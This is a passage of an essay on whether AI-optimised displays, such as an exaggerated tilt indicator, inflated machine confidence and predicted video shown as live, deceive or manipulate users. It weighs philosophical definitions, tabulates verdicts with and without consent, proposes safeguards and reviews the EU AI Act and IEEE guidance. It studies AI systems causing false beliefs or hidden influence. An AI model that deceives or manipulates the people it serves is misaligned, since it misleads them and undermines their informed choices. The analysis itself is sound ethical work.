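Whether this is deception depends on which belief we look at. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) cites the traditional definition, roughly that a deceiver intentionally causes a belief that they know or think is false. The designer doesn't deceive pilots about the craft, but does deceive them about the indicator if the designer keeps quiet so that they will go on assuming it matches the craft.

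If a display means "the craft is leaning this far", then a reading of 14.3° is false, even though the pilot ends up with the right belief. Once the designer tells the pilot about the exaggeration, both understand that the reading is adjusted, so it no longer means that the craft is leaning by 14.3°.

Berger also reports a definition by the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), under which something can deceive if it can behave in ways that cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, because this helps it reach its goals. This suggests asking whether the display would still work if the person knew about the alteration. An inflated confidence figure probably wouldn't, but an exaggerated tilt indicator might.

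Berger thinks that definitions based on behaviour include too many simple cases, and proposes a narrower one for strategic deception. The machine must represent the truth, want the other party to believe something false, and expect its behaviour to bring this about. Berger uses "want" and "believe" so broadly that even a thermostat has simple versions of both. ASE still wouldn't count as strategically deceiving the pilot about the tilt indicator. Its formula scores only what the pilot believes about the craft, so it has no goal for what the pilot believes about the indicator. The company that decides not to mention the exaggeration might have such a goal.

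### Tarsney's definition

Tarsney defines deception by its effect on the person rather than by the machine's mental states. In his account, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where someone has given her all the relevant information available to humanity and enough time to think. He suggests that KL divergence, which ASE also uses, could measure the distance between the two sets of beliefs.

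ASE, however, moves the person towards the assistant's belief, while Tarsney's definition concerns the belief that she herself would endorse. For the tilt, the two beliefs are normally the same, since a pilot with the sensor's records and plenty of time would accept 10°. But a driver might study a slope sensor's records and still not trust it on wet ground. A display that pulled her towards the sensor's estimate would then be deceptive by Tarsney's definition, even if the sensor turned out to be right.

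The definition is lenient in another way, because it compares the person's belief with what she believed before the statement. Suppose the craft is leaning by 10° and the gentle pilot, who reads angles correctly, starts out thinking it is level. The exaggerated indicator makes this pilot believe the lean is 14.3°. The error has fallen from 10° to 4.3°, so the display isn't deceptive by this test, although a plain display would have left no error. It would be fairer to compare the person's belief after seeing an altered display with what she would have believed after seeing the plain one.

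### Deception by robots

John Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of robot deception: false signals about the outside world, pretended feelings, and hidden abilities. Rosero and colleagues later turned these into stories for their survey. Danaher considers hidden abilities the most serious because they can amount to betrayal. A false tilt angle belongs to the first kind, but secretly recording how the pilot steers would be a hidden ability.

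Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey (2021), in *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!*, argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it to. They focus on the resulting harm, for instance when a vulnerable person overestimates what a robot can do. On their view, we could say that the indicator deceives the gentle pilot, even though the designer only meant to help. On the traditional definition, the designer has misjudged the pilot's perception but hasn't deceived the pilot about the craft.

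I find the traditional approach useful mainly for deciding whom to blame. The Sharkeys' approach is more useful for deciding what to build, I think, because a remote driver who thinks a predicted picture is live is in danger whether or not anyone meant to mislead them.

### Is it manipulation?

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) introduces manipulation as a way to get a person to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Good advice does this too, so philosophers have looked for what makes manipulation different.

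One idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, but that can't be all it involves if manipulation is what makes the inflated confidence figure objectionable. People reason from that figure, starting from a false premise. The exaggerated indicator does seem to bypass reasoning, because it acts on what pilots see before they have thought about it, but a plain indicator also acts on what they see.

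Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, say that influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, and that manipulators steer people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses without their knowledge. This describes an undisclosed optimised display uncomfortably well, since the display relies on a weakness that the software has measured. Telling people about it removes this objection. Tarsney doubts that secrecy is essential, though, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know exactly what is going on.

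Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential, and describes such trickery as an attempt to make people violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. A designer who wants the pilot to believe that a 10° tilt is 10° isn't trying to give them a false belief about the craft, unlike one who wants to frighten them into believing it is 20°.

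The second designer's method resembles a tactic listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, heightening someone's fear to change their mind. Another listed tactic is making a person doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on advice. Inflated confidence is close to this, because it probably works by making people less attached to their first answers. That helps them when the advice is better than their answer, but the designer knows only that the advice is better on average, not whether it is better for the question they are answering.

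Michael Klenk thinks the problem is indifference, by which he means that manipulators choose whatever influence works and don't aim to show people reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he used to call this carelessness, but the word made people think of lazy manipulators when many are cunning. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, without caring whether it is true. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* applies a similar idea to software. We can explain software's influence by what it optimises for, whether or not it has intentions.

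ASE is close to a pure case of this indifference. Its formula rewards the right belief regardless of the reasons for it, so ASE would mention a fountain that isn't there if that led to the right belief. If the designer allows only true messages, each one gives the walker a fact she can reason from. The words "gym machine" could therefore be manipulative when one guide says them but not when another does.

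A defender of the tilt indicator could answer that the craft's tilt is the reason to fire a thruster, and that the exaggeration helps the pilot perceive that tilt correctly, much as a hearing aid helps someone hear an argument. I think this defense works for errors of perception. It doesn't work for the confidence figure, because the person's reason for following the advice is the machine's actual confidence, which the display conceals.

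### Four displays, with and without consent

The table shows where these tests disagree, assuming that each assistant is right about the world and has an accurate user model. A person consents if they learn in advance how the display will alter what they see and agree to it. Each cell gives the answer without consent, then the answer with consent.

| | Landmark chosen for a blind walker | Exaggerated tilt indicator | Predicted video frame shown as live | Inflated machine confidence |
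|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the task? | No / No | No / No | No / No | No / No |
| False belief about the display? | No / No | Yes / No | Yes / Perhaps | Yes / No |
| Bypasses reasoning? | No / No | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | No / No |
| Hidden influence? | Partly / No | Yes / No | Yes / Partly | Yes / No |
| Indifferent to giving reasons? | No / No | Arguable / Arguable | Yes / Partly | Yes / Yes |

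The cell entries are judgment calls, and someone who holds one of the accounts might fill in a few differently. The landmark column assumes that the guide can send only true messages.

The landmark is the easiest case. The walker knows that a guide can't mention everything, and what she hears is true. She could still be misled if she expected the guide to warn her about a wet floor and it mentioned only landmarks, but one sentence of explanation would prevent that.

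If the pilot consents to the altered tilt indicator, the only clear objection left is that it bypasses reasoning, which a plain indicator also does. If the pilot hasn't consented, the verdict depends on whether we care more about what the pilot believes about the craft or about the instrument. I think secrecy is hard to justify here, because the indicator may work just as well on a pilot who knows about the alteration, in which case the designer gains very little by deceiving them.

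Consent is a weaker justification for showing a predicted video frame. A driver who agreed to see predictions may still not know whether the current picture is one, and a pedestrian whom the prediction leaves out hasn't agreed to its use.

Inflated confidence is the hardest alteration to defend. People who know exactly how the machine inflates its figures can undo the correction. Those who know only vaguely that it does this may consent to it, but they can't tell how sure the machine is. A designer who wants to keep the benefit could show the true figure and say separately that people tend to give a machine's advice too little weight.

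All this changes if the user model is wrong. The gentle pilot would then have a false belief about the craft itself. The pilot's consent to the display wouldn't justify this, because the pilot agreed to have a misperception corrected and had none to correct.

### Safeguards

Consent means more if people can try the display in a simulator before they decide. If the simulator showed pilots who overrate their eyesight their own errors, it would also answer part of Ahlstrom-Vij's worry. Some pilots would still refuse, and respecting their refusal means accepting some worse landings. Where an employer requires the display, a driver's agreement means little unless the driver can refuse without losing work.

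Since ASE refits its user model after every run, the pilot can't approve each setting. They could instead approve a range, such as letting the indicator lean up to one and a half times as far as the craft. The software would need the pilot's approval again to exceed that limit.

A visible mark, such as a coloured border, could show that a video frame is a prediction, with the age of the last real frame beside it. This would help a driver decide when to slow down, but it is one more thing to look at. A small sign on the tilt indicator would tell a co-pilot or a new user that the angle shown has been adjusted from the sensor's reading. It might also tempt the pilot to subtract the exaggeration, so the pilot should learn beforehand not to do this.

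A switch to the plain display lets people withdraw their consent at any time. But if the pilot presses it during a manoeuvre, the indicator drops from 14.3° to 10°, and to a pilot who perceives 70% of the angle, the craft will seem to roll back by 3°. The change should therefore come with a clear signal, and preferably happen at a safe moment. This may not be possible if the software fails in flight.

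Tarsney proposes "extreme transparency" for AI-generated text, which would require publishers to disclose the model, the prompt and the unedited output. The equivalent for a display is a log of the true readings, which accident investigators would also need. A pilot could use the log to check afterwards how the software had changed what they saw. But someone could also learn from the log how well the pilot perceives tilt and whether this is getting worse. Employers or insurers might want that information, so access should be limited.

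The designer can limit the assistant's aims by restricting it to a short list of quantities, such as tilt and speed, and by not rewarding it for sales or for particular decisions by the user. But a spoken guide that can send only true messages could still serve a shop's interests through the routes it chooses, so someone also has to check how it chooses them.

Outsiders could test whether the display does what its designer says. Tarsney suggests comparing what people believe before and after they see a system's output with what they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as possible. He thinks this would take thousands of hours of work for a single language model. It would be much easier for a tilt indicator, because there is only one question and a sensor can supply the answer. A regulator could require this test for both the plain and the altered display before the altered one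 went on sale.

Tarsney also proposes separate AI systems that would check other systems' statements and add missing context. A simple version for displays would raise an alarm when the gap between the reading and the picture exceeded the agreed range. It would catch extreme exaggeration, but it would miss cases where the software misjudged a gentle pilot and the gap stayed within that range.

### What the law and standards say

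Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they meet three conditions. The system must materially distort people's behaviour, or be meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

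A tilt indicator that works is probably outside the ban, even if nobody told the pilot that it exaggerates, because it improves the pilot's ability to decide and makes harm less likely. One that contributed to a crash by misleading a gentle pilot is a harder case. The Act's preamble says the provider needn't have intended the harm, but a regulator would still have to show that the exaggeration was a deceptive or manipulative technique, and the philosophers disagree about how to define those terms.

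The preamble also says the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation. It gives explicit consent as an example of the standards such treatment should meet. This matters for robots that show patients less force than the patients are exerting, because the method relies on distortions too small to notice. A patient could consent in advance to the screen sometimes being wrong, without being told when or by how much.

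The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. But they give designers a practical reason to tell people about an altered display, even when the designers expect it to do only good.

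A separate part of the Act requires companies whose systems generate synthetic images or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. Predicted video frames may well come under this rule, although it exempts some systems, such as those that don't substantially alter the input. A mark that only software can read would not help the driver.

The IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards, goes further in its voluntary recommendations, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019). It says people should opt in to nudging by machines and be able to check the facts behind a nudge before accepting or rejecting it. It also calls for logs that would let people find out who nudged them, how and why. Someone landing a craft has no time to check facts before each movement of the indicator, so they would have to accept or refuse the nudging before the flight.

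The same document allows that emotionally responsive machines might deceive people for those people's benefit. The designer would have to justify the deception, and an outside authority, such as a licensing body, should certify the justification. If regulators treated optimised displays this way, a company couldn't exaggerate a reading just because its own tests looked good.

The IEEE also has a project, P7008, for a standard on ethical nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. The project description defines nudges as open or hidden suggestions or manipulations that aim to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. A tilt indicator designed to correct a pilot's belief seems to fit this definition, because its maker wants to correct the belief in order to influence how the pilot steers.
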